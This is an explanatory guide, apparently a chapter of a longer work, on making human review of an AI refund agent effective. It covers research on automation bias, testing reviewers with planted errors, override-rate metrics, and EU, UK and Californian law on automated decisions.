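The cost comparison assumed that reviewers catch half of the refund agent's errors and wrongly overturn 1% of its correct outputs. Nobody had measured either figure, and a small change in one of them could make a different mode the cheapest. The organisation chart shows who reviews the refunds, but not whether she notices the wrong ones. If she approves everything, Recommend mode gives the same results as Autonomous mode but takes longer and adds the cost of her salary.

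### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can stop an error only if she has time to check the case, the expertise to recognise a mistake, the information that would reveal it, the authority to refuse, and a workload light enough for her to stay attentive. For example, an expert who has 90 seconds to review each refund may do no better than a novice who has four minutes.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues break these conditions down further in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). They treat monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong, and ask whether the cues are available, whether the overseer can detect them and whether she interprets them correctly. Suppose a fraudster sends the retailer the same photograph of a broken kettle from two accounts. If the approval screen shows only the agent's summary, the reviewer has no cue. If it shows both photographs as thumbnails, she may not notice that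 they match. If she notices but has never dealt with return fraud, she may not see the match as a sign of fraud.

She must also be able and willing to act. Formal authority to refuse is of little use if her manager questions all her refusals but never her approvals. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. They add that people are bad at long periods of passive monitoring. This is a particular problem for Decide mode, where a supervisor may watch for hours without having to act.

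### Whether adding a person improves decisions

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone. For decisions between fixed options, such as approving or refusing, this shortfall was 0.27.

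The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better on their own. When people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One experiment used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. Reviewers whose skill stays the same also add less as the agent improves, as in the refund example when the error rate fell from 4% to 2%.

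The experiments varied widely, and they predate most of the language models that companies now use. But in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the findings are directly relevant to Recommend mode.

Medical trials with language models have since produced similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on using language models for second opinions, summarises several. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that they did better than the AI alone.

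### Automation bias with language models

One reason for these results is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A retailer therefore can't assume its reviewers will catch errors at the rate found in someone else's study, but it can learn from that study which conditions to test.

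A persuasive justification can make a wrong answer harder to reject. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians were right at first and the assistant was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did.

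These groups are small, and the physicians themselves judged the citations, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, quoting a clause of the returns policy could make a refund agent's mistakes more convincing. The study's counts imply that the assistant's answers were right in 87.5% of the decisions. The physicians would have scored higher on average by accepting every answer, although they could not have known that at the time.

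Training in AI may not remove the bias. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a talk announcement from the Saudi university KAUST, describes a randomised trial of AI-trained physicians. When a language model gave them a confident but wrong diagnosis, they were 14 percentage points less accurate than unassisted physicians. However, the abstract of *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, apparently about the same trial, says the comparison group received error-free AI advice. If the abstract is right, some of the 14-point gap reflects the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice.

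People catch some kinds of error much more often than others. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers planted errors and told participants the figures came from an AI. Participants caught 82% of slips such as confused digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only if they understood the reporting rules. A refund reviewer might likewise notice $400 in place of $40 but miss an exception in the returns policy.

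Beck and colleagues also required some participants to correct any figure they rejected. These participants missed more errors but overturned fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. If the retailer's reviewers can approve a refund with one click but must write a reason for refusing it, they may miss more errors too. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference in the experiment.

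People may also not realize that they have missed something. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reported on 36 programmers who each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automated checks. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts at these tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 attempts where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

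Skill at the underlying task helped. Beginners in Python, the programming language used, fixed 17% of these defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The retailer should probably choose reviewers for their knowledge of refunds over their use of AI, and it shouldn't rely on how confident reviewers feel.

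### What happens when the workload doubles

Short experiments can't show how review changes as volume rises over months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the product.

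The company reached its goal after ten months. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

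The quality measures did not get worse. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to open a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code than to open a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught the errors, the earlier human reviews may have caught few, or the damage may not show up in these measures. He and colleagues warn that reversals and quick fixes miss many defects and long-term maintenance problems. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

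The study therefore doesn't prove that lighter review led to worse software. But if a company had assumed in 2025 that a colleague would look at every change, it would have been wrong about almost a third of them by 2026. The retailer should test its reviewers at both the launch volume and the volume it expects a year later.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that a weak safeguard can be worse than openly having none. He examined 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use such systems. He concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. For example, judges in several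 parts of the US frequently detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing.

Green argues from this that oversight policies make flawed systems seem safe enough to use and move the blame from the leaders who chose the system to the employee who operates it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The retailer could do something similar on a smaller scale if it gave a reviewer 90 seconds to decide and then blamed her for approving a wrongful account closure.

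Gaube and colleagues accept that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, but they treat this as a design problem. In their framework, oversight is a deliberate activity with named people, and it is effective to the extent that it reduces harm. They also divide the work among several layers. A reviewer might correct individual refunds while a data scientist watches for patterns across thousands and a compliance officer checks that the company meets its obligations.

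Gaube and colleagues tried a template based on the framework in four areas: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. Finding such risks is useful for planning, but Gaube and colleagues do not report how many errors the resulting arrangements caught, so their work doesn't refute Green's evidence.

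The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Green does not want governments simply to remove the human and let the algorithm decide. He proposes that before agencies adopt a system, they show that people can oversee it, first in experiments with laypeople and then with the practitioners who would use it. He would also require public review and approval. A company that tests its reviewers but publishes nothing would meet only part of his demand, but it would at least know whether its safeguard works.

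Green also objects that even perfect reviewers can't fix a system that accurately does the wrong thing. Suppose the retailer's policy is to close any account with more than ten returns a year, including those of customers who return clothes often because a disability makes it hard to find ones that fit. A reviewer who applied the policy perfectly would approve all those closures. A test of reviewers can't reveal this problem, so someone has to question the policy itself.

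### A reviewer test before launch

The retailer can test its reviewers by giving them cases with known answers, including some errors, under the conditions in which they will work.

1. Choose people who will do the job. Give them the final approval screen, the planned quota and the same power to refuse that they will have after launch.
2. Collect past cases for which experienced employees have already established the right answer without seeing the agent's proposal. Include errors of the kinds the agent makes, at about the rate it makes them.
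3. Run full shifts at the expected volume, so that the results include the last hour of the day.
4. Count the errors caught, the errors missed, the correct outputs approved and the correct outputs overturned.

The product owner and the data scientist should agree on the minimum acceptable catch rate before the test. Otherwise, a team that wants to launch may decide afterwards that 35% is acceptable.

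The best errors to plant are ones the agent has made, because they are likely to be more realistic than errors an employee invents. The data scientist already has 60 from her 2,000 test requests. The retailer should report the results by type of error, since an average could hide a gap like the one between 82% and 31% in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

An error should count as caught only if the customer ends up with the right outcome. If the agent proposes a $60 refund when the correct amount is $40, and the reviewer refuses to pay anything, the customer still gets the wrong amount. The test should also run on a copy of the payment system, so that missed errors don't affect real payments.

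A few reviewers should handle the same cases as their colleagues, but without seeing the agent's proposals. If they do better, the proposals are misleading their colleagues, and redesigning the screen may help more than adding staff.

People usually try harder when they know someone is testing them. If employees already review refunds, the retailer can warn them that test cases will appear in their normal queue over the next few months, without saying when. If the job is new, the reviewers will know they are in a trial, and the result will probably somewhat overstate how well they would do in normal work.

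### How many errors the test needs

The number of errors determines how precise the catch rate will be. For a catch rate d and a margin of error m, at the usual 95% confidence level, the number needed is about:

1.96² × d(1 − d) ÷ m²

With a catch rate of 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or 96 errors. If 4% of the cases are wrong, the retailer needs 96 ÷ 0.04 = 2,400 cases. At four minutes each, they take 160 hours and cost $3,600 in wages. Eight full-time reviewers could finish them in just under three days. The retailer could also use the 2,304 correct outputs to measure how often reviewers overturn good decisions. If they overturn 1%, the margin on that rate is about 0.4 percentage points.

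A margin of error of ten points may be too wide, because a measured catch rate of 50% could still mean a true rate below about 43%, the break-even point in the cost comparison. Narrowing the margin to seven points takes 196 errors and 4,900 cases.

The formula also assumes that each error is a separate test, but reviewers differ. If eight people each see 12 errors and two of the eight approve everything, another group of the same size could produce a very different average. The retailer should look at each person's results and treat the calculated margin as a minimum.

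Making half the cases wrong would reduce the retailer's test to 192 cases, or about 13 hours of review, but would probably overstate how vigilant the reviewers will be in their normal work. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. After a long run of harmless bags, they tend to stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they raise an alarm. In a test with many bad refunds, reviewers will expect to find more of them.

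Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment gives a hint of this. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task between the failure and the hidden defect. These numbers are small, and participants overall caught about the same share of hidden defects before an obvious failure as after one.

Nobody knows how strong the prevalence effect would be for refunds, so the retailer could measure it by running the test at two error rates. It could also use the shortcut as a quick first test. If reviewers catch only 30% of errors when half the cases are wrong, they are unlikely to do better when 4% are, and the retailer can skip the longer test. If they catch 90%, the retailer still needs the longer test.

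Testing reviewers on even 96 errors may be impractical when an action is rare. If the agent proposes five account closures a day, collecting 2,400 cases would take 480 days. The retailer could instead plant 30 wrongful closures over several weeks. Even if reviewers caught all 30, they might still miss up to 10% of wrongful closures, by the rule of thumb used earlier for rare harms (three divided by the number of tests).

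### When reviewers fail the test

A poor result doesn't have to rule out human review. The retailer can reduce the quota, show the customer's photograph at full size or make refusing as easy as approving, then repeat the test. It can also ask the reviewer to enter an amount before she sees the agent's. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm's advice when they were first asked for a preliminary decision. The extra step takes time, so the retailer should also measure how long each review now takes.

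If the results stay poor, the retailer should compare the modes using the catch rate it measured. It may find that a payment cap or a 24-hour hold protects it better than a reviewer. It should also stop describing the reviewer as a safeguard in its risk documents, because an executive may be relying on the reviewer when accepting the residual risk.

### Override rates and response times

The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that people reject or change. Many companies will prefer to track it because they can calculate it without planting errors, but very different situations can produce the same rate. The invented figures below are for 1,000 refunds.

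| Situation | Agent's errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Override rate | Wrong outcomes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agent, fair reviewers | 40 | 20 | 10 | 3% | 30 |
| Good agent, excellent reviewers | 20 | 20 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Average agent, reviewers who reject at random | 40 | 1 | 29 | 3% | 68 |

A manager who saw only the 3% could not tell these teams apart, although one of them leaves more refunds wrong than the agent would have alone.

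A very low override rate is just as ambiguous. If reviewers override five refunds in 1,000, the agent may have made only five errors, all of which they caught. Or it may have made 40, with the reviewers approving most of its work without checking it. Planted errors can distinguish these cases, because careful reviewers would catch nearly all of them, while reviewers who rarely check would catch about one in eight.

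The retailer shouldn't set a minimum override rate to prevent rubber-stamping. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. But a reviewer can meet a quota of refusals by turning down honest customers, and she has to refuse more of them as the agent improves.

Response times are also hard to interpret. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect after finding it. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people spent the same average time, 55 seconds, on the figures they judged correctly as on those they got wrong.

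A very short review time can show that no real review took place. If careful employees need at least 40 seconds to open the photograph and read the policy clause, someone who approves after five seconds can't have done both. A long review time is weak evidence of care, since the reviewer may have been away from the desk. Logs of typing and mouse movements don't solve this problem. The programmers who fixed hidden defects went without typing for 62% of the time, compared with 43% for those who missed them, so a manager who equated activity with effort could criticise the most careful reviewers.

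## What the law requires and rules out

A reviewer who approves everything wastes the retailer's money and may also cause it to break the law. EU and UK data protection law treats a decision as fully automated if the person involved adds nothing meaningful to it. The retailer's lawyer therefore has to say which modes each action class may run in, and on what conditions.

Many actions raise no legal difficulty. The retailer may send a message about a late parcel in any mode, because the message hardly affects anyone's rights. Account closures are harder, and what the law requires can differ between customers in Paris, London and Los Angeles.

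### Decisions based solely on automated processing

The main EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also binds companies elsewhere that sell to people in the EU. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The right works as a ban, so a company must comply even if no customer objects.

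The GDPR generally bars companies from making solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision.

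The two exceptions a retailer might use, contractual necessity and consent, are narrow. The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's data protection regulators, says in its guidelines that automation isn't necessary for a contract if a less intrusive method would work as well. Even if each review took half an hour, an employee could check the refund agent's five account closures a day in two and a half hours, so the retailer would struggle to show that it had to automate them. Consent must be freely given, so a sentence in the terms of sale wouldn't be enough.

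Decide mode doesn't avoid Article 22 either, because an employee who can reopen an account after the agent has closed it took no part in closing it. Under the similar UK test, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. For decisions with serious effects, the legal distinction is therefore between Recommend mode and the other two. A supervisor who can reverse mistakes is still useful where an exception to Article 22 applies, because she can provide the human intervention a customer may request.

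The closest real case to the retailer's account closures is Uber's. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings, which cover 2018 to 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were inactive. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these automatic decisions.

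Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts. According to the Greek news report *Ολλανδία* (Newsbeast), Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations. It also says that only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber ended the practices in 2021 and 2022, and its current policies include human review, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026).

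No court has given a final ruling on the fine, but the regulator clearly thought that even a temporary suspension could be significant. Rijo (2026) points out in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the GDPR doesn't prohibit a company from scoring or deactivating drivers. Uber's problem was that nobody assessed a driver's case before she lost her income.

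IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) links the case to the Platform Work Directive, a newer and stricter EU law that requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The directive protects workers, so it wouldn't cover the retailer's customers.

### When a recommendation counts as the decision

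A recommendation can itself be the decision, even if a person has to approve it. The EU's Court of Justice established this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to pay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and said that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

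The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision, SCHUFA would escape the duties attached to such decisions, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

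If the retailer buys fraud scores from another company and closes almost every account with a high score, the supplier may be making automated decisions under Article 22. The SCHUFA case applies less directly to a retailer that runs its own agent, because the same company then produces the recommendation and acts on it. A court would probably ask whether the employee's approval was more than a formality. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement".

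In an earlier case, in 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber on this point. Uber had deactivated drivers for alleged fraud and argued that employees had been involved, but the court wasn't satisfied that their role had been much more than symbolic. An arrangement that a company calls Recommend mode can therefore count in law as Decide or Autonomous.

The SCHUFA judgment doesn't specify how often a person must depart from a score to show that she is making the decision. A very low override rate is a warning sign that she isn't, but it doesn't prove it. The retailer would have a better defence if it could show what the reviewer examined in each case and how many planted errors she caught.

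Using software to choose which cases to investigate is less risky. In advice to the Dutch government, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted automated risk selection without a specific law, provided that the public body had checked for discrimination beforehand and kept checking. According to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, officials may use the selection to decide whether to ask questions or gather information, but any consequences for the person must wait for meaningful human handling. The advice concerned tax, benefits and customs authorities, but the retailer could separate a fraud flag from an account closure in the same way.

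### Regulators' tests for meaningful involvement

The most detailed guidance comes from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from March of that year. Many of its questions concern the time, knowledge, information and authority that reviewers need, which the retailer would already examine in a reviewer test. The authority adds several points that are easy to miss when setting up an approval step:

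- The reviewer needs room to consider facts that the algorithm doesn't have. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment.
- The screen shouldn't push her towards an answer. A red risk score or the label "potential fraudster" can influence her before she has looked at the evidence.
- She needs a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. If one person can't know both the subject and the technology, the authority suggests a team.
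- The employer shouldn't frighten her into agreeing. At Poland's public employment services, a handbook told staff that the system recorded every correction, and they rarely went against the algorithm for fear of punishment.
- The company's own interests shouldn't decide the case. The authority gives the example of an insurance intermediary that tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

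The authority also considers human involvement less meaningful if a person only checks a finished output, especially when she can't see how the algorithm reached it, though a thorough check at that point may still be enough. This is a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to let reviewers form a view before they see the agent's proposal.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published the final version of its document on meaningful human intervention on 23 July 2025. It calls the document a tool, not a checklist, and says that the circumstances of each case are decisive. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the final version keeps the division into people, technology, process and governance, and includes override rates among the things to monitor. The authority's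 announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), says that the text doesn't settle what counts as a "decision" or when a decision significantly affects someone.

The ICO's approach is similar. Its earlier guidance, as described in Pinsent Masons' *What meaningful human oversight of AI should look like*, requires reviewers to weigh up the recommendation, consider all the input data and take other factors into account. They must also have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The ICO holds senior leaders and data scientists responsible for this, as well as the reviewers. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

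Neither regulator sets a minimum catch rate. A reviewer who studies every case and has full authority may satisfy the legal test and still miss half the errors. Another might catch 90% of planted errors in a trial but, on a busy day, approve cases without studying them, and then the trial result wouldn't help the retailer much. The retailer needs evidence both that its reviewers can catch errors and that they review the cases in practice.

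### The UK's looser rules

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply from 5 February 2026 and aren't retroactive. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

The rules apply to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The UK GDPR requires anyone judging that involvement to consider how far the decision is based on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act's matching provision for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), requires the same. Profiling is likely to matter for account closures, because the agent uses a customer's past behaviour to predict whether she is dishonest.

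A UK company can now rely on its legitimate interests to automate such a decision. The law firm Mills & Reeve, in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), stresses that this wouldn't necessarily have made Uber's process legal in the UK. A company relying on legitimate interests must still tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health information.

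The ICO interprets the rules broadly. It proposes to treat any "conclusion or outcome" of a certain kind as a decision, according to Wiggin's *Automated decision-making*. Its examples of significant effects include effects on someone's finances or access to credit, employment, housing and public services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling* (2026).

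These readings come from the ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which was open for consultation until 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) reported in August that the ICO planned to issue final guidance that summer. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, isn't expected to take effect until 2027.

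In October 2026 the ICO also opened a call for evidence on AI agents, which will close on 20 November (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). The ICO's director of technology regulation said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". Heaton adds that responsibility falls mainly on the business using the tool rather than the company that built it.

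### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The GDPR regulates how a company reaches a decision about a person, while the EU's AI Act classifies a system mainly by its purpose. The AI Act bans a few uses, such as most systems that infer employees' emotions at work, and human approval doesn't make them lawful. It lists others as high-risk, including systems that rank job applicants or assess whether someone is creditworthy.

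A high-risk system is still high-risk in recommend mode. In draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, the European Commission says that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" (Data Protection Report, 2026). A tool intended to rank job applicants has the same purpose whether or not a recruiter approves the ranking.

The Act exempts some systems that do only limited work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. Under the draft guidelines, software that schedules job interviews can qualify, but software that scores applicants' answers can't. A system that profiles people can't be exempt. How people use a system may help show that its task is narrow, but a company can't get an exemption just by adding an approval step.

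The duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system. A retailer that builds and uses its own agent is both. A deployer can also become a provider without meaning to, for example by setting up a general-purpose chatbot to sift CVs.

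Article 14 governs the provider's design. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The design must enable them to:

- understand the system's relevant abilities and limits, and monitor its operation;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

The Commission's original proposal, which Pinsent Masons quotes, would have required overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. The final Act replaced "fully" with "properly", a more realistic standard for systems that even their developers don't fully understand.

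Article 14 of the AI Act allows different modes of oversight, provided they suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so a supervisor with a working stop button may be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, for which the Act generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Complying with the AI Act doesn't satisfy the GDPR, so a lender with a well-designed Decide mode for refusing loans might still need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

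Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious enough risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must generally tell them about it. If a deployer assigns nobody to watch the system at night, the provider can't meet these duties on its behalf.

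Companies have more time to prepare than the Act first gave them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the postponed start dates for the rules: 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as machinery.

The May guidelines are drafts, and even a final version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They cover only classification, but the Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, which should help with Article 14. The European standards are incomplete. When Data Protection Report published its article, the standards bodies had released three drafts for comment, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. A provider designing an oversight screen must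 therefore work mainly from the Act, and should check for newer guidance before settling the design.

The refund agent is probably not high-risk. The list doesn't cover a retailer's customer accounts, and its entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud. This would change if the agent also decided which customers could pay by instalments. An AI tool that evaluated the reviewers' own performance could be high-risk, since the list covers monitoring and evaluating workers.

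### Assessments that the law requires

Recommend mode doesn't excuse a company from assessing the system in advance. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when a company extensively evaluates people by automated means and uses the results to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Unlike Article 22, this rule isn't limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. The retailer would probably need a DPIA for account closures even if an employee carefully reviewed every one.

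A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to people and the measures to address those risks. If a high risk would remain, the company must consult the regulator before it begins processing. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wants the DPIA to record how far people are involved and at what stage. It also advises companies to test the algorithm with its reviewers before launch and include the results in the DPIA. The tests should show how long reviewers need, what knowledge they lack and which relevant facts the algorithm leaves out.

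The AI Act also requires some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. These deployers are mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that assess creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. The deployer must describe who the system could harm, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The assessment can build on an existing data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

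Under both assessments, a company has to justify in words the human role it chooses, and a regulator may later disagree. Canada's questionnaire instead produces a score that determines the role.

### California's narrower rules

California is an example of how a different definition can change the result. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties.

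The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

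| | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | ICO | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer considers | All relevant data, including facts the algorithm lacks | All the input data and other factors | The output and any other relevant information |
| What she must know | How to decide the case, and roughly how the algorithm works | How to interpret and challenge the output | How to interpret and use the output |
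| What she can do | Overrule the algorithm without fear of punishment | Change the outcome before it takes effect | Make or change the decision |
| Result if she meets the test | Article 22 doesn't apply | Articles 22A to 22D don't apply | The automated decision rules don't apply |

California's definition is about as demanding as the European tests, but it applies to fewer decisions. These "significant decisions" provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, work or healthcare. A business that automates one must give notice beforehand and explain its use of the technology on request. It must usually also offer an opt-out, though it can sometimes offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead.

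Deactivating a driver could fall under California's rules because it affects her work. Closing an ordinary shopping account wouldn't, unless it also denied the customer something on the list, such as an instalment plan. These rules would therefore let the retailer use any mode for most Californian account closures, although consumer protection and discrimination law would still apply.

### The refund agent's account closures

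Under the GDPR, the first issue is whether closing a shopping account is serious enough for Article 22 to apply. The lawyer should assume that it is, even though losing an account with one retailer is less serious than losing a job. The EDPB's guidelines give cancelling a contract as an example of a legal effect, and a customer's account usually comes with a contract. The customer might also lose store credit or the means to return a faulty kettle.

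Since neither the contract exception nor consent is likely to help, account closures for EU customers belong in Recommend mode, and the employee's review can't be a formality. Before the account closes, the employee should see the customer's reply, the order history and the evidence that led the agent to flag the account. The screen should display "same photograph used in two claims" instead of a red fraud score. The employee must be free to keep the account open, and the retailer shouldn't count that against her.

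The 24-hour pause on refunds, which the agent would impose in Decide mode, is easier to defend because delaying a $40 refund by a day is far less serious than a suspension that stops a driver from earning. But the pause must end after a day, because if the agent could renew it every morning, the pause would soon resemble an account suspension.

Refusing a small refund may need more legal care than the sum suggests. A customer with a broken kettle often has a legal right to a remedy, so a refusal arguably affects her legal position. The same applies if she asks for $60 and the AI agent pays $40. The safest rule for small refunds would let the agent pay valid claims in full without approval, but send any refusal or reduction to an employee.

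The table sets out the position for EU customers. It assumes that the retailer doesn't offer credit.

| Action | What the law rules out | What it requires | What the retailer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering order-status questions | No mode | Customers must know they are dealing with AI, and the retailer must protect their data | The mode |
| Paying refunds in full | Probably no mode | General data protection duties | The mode and the payment limit |
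| Refusing or reducing refunds | Arguably Decide and Autonomous, unless an exception applies | Meaningful review, or the safeguards that come with the exception | How to organise and staff the review |
| Pausing refunds for 24 hours | Probably no mode | Clear information about the pause | Its length and who can lift it |
| Closing accounts | Decide and Autonomous, unless an exception applies | Meaningful review before closure, and probably a DPIA | Whether to use AI at all, and any checks beyond the minimum |

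UK law would let the retailer close British customers' accounts automatically if it added the safeguards. Doing so would save perhaps an hour or two of review a day, but the retailer would have to run a second process and hear complaints from honest customers after closing their accounts. If executives have ruled out closing any account without an employee looking at the case, that limit applies in Britain too, although the law doesn't require it.

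## Making, recording and enforcing the decision

For refunds over $50 that the agent pays in full, the law probably lets the retailer choose any mode. Somebody still has to make that choice, and the software has to enforce it. Otherwise, a team could argue about a refund limit for weeks and then launch with whatever number an engineer entered during testing.

### From proposal to acceptance

The decision takes four steps for each action class:

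1. The product owner proposes a mode and gives her reasons.
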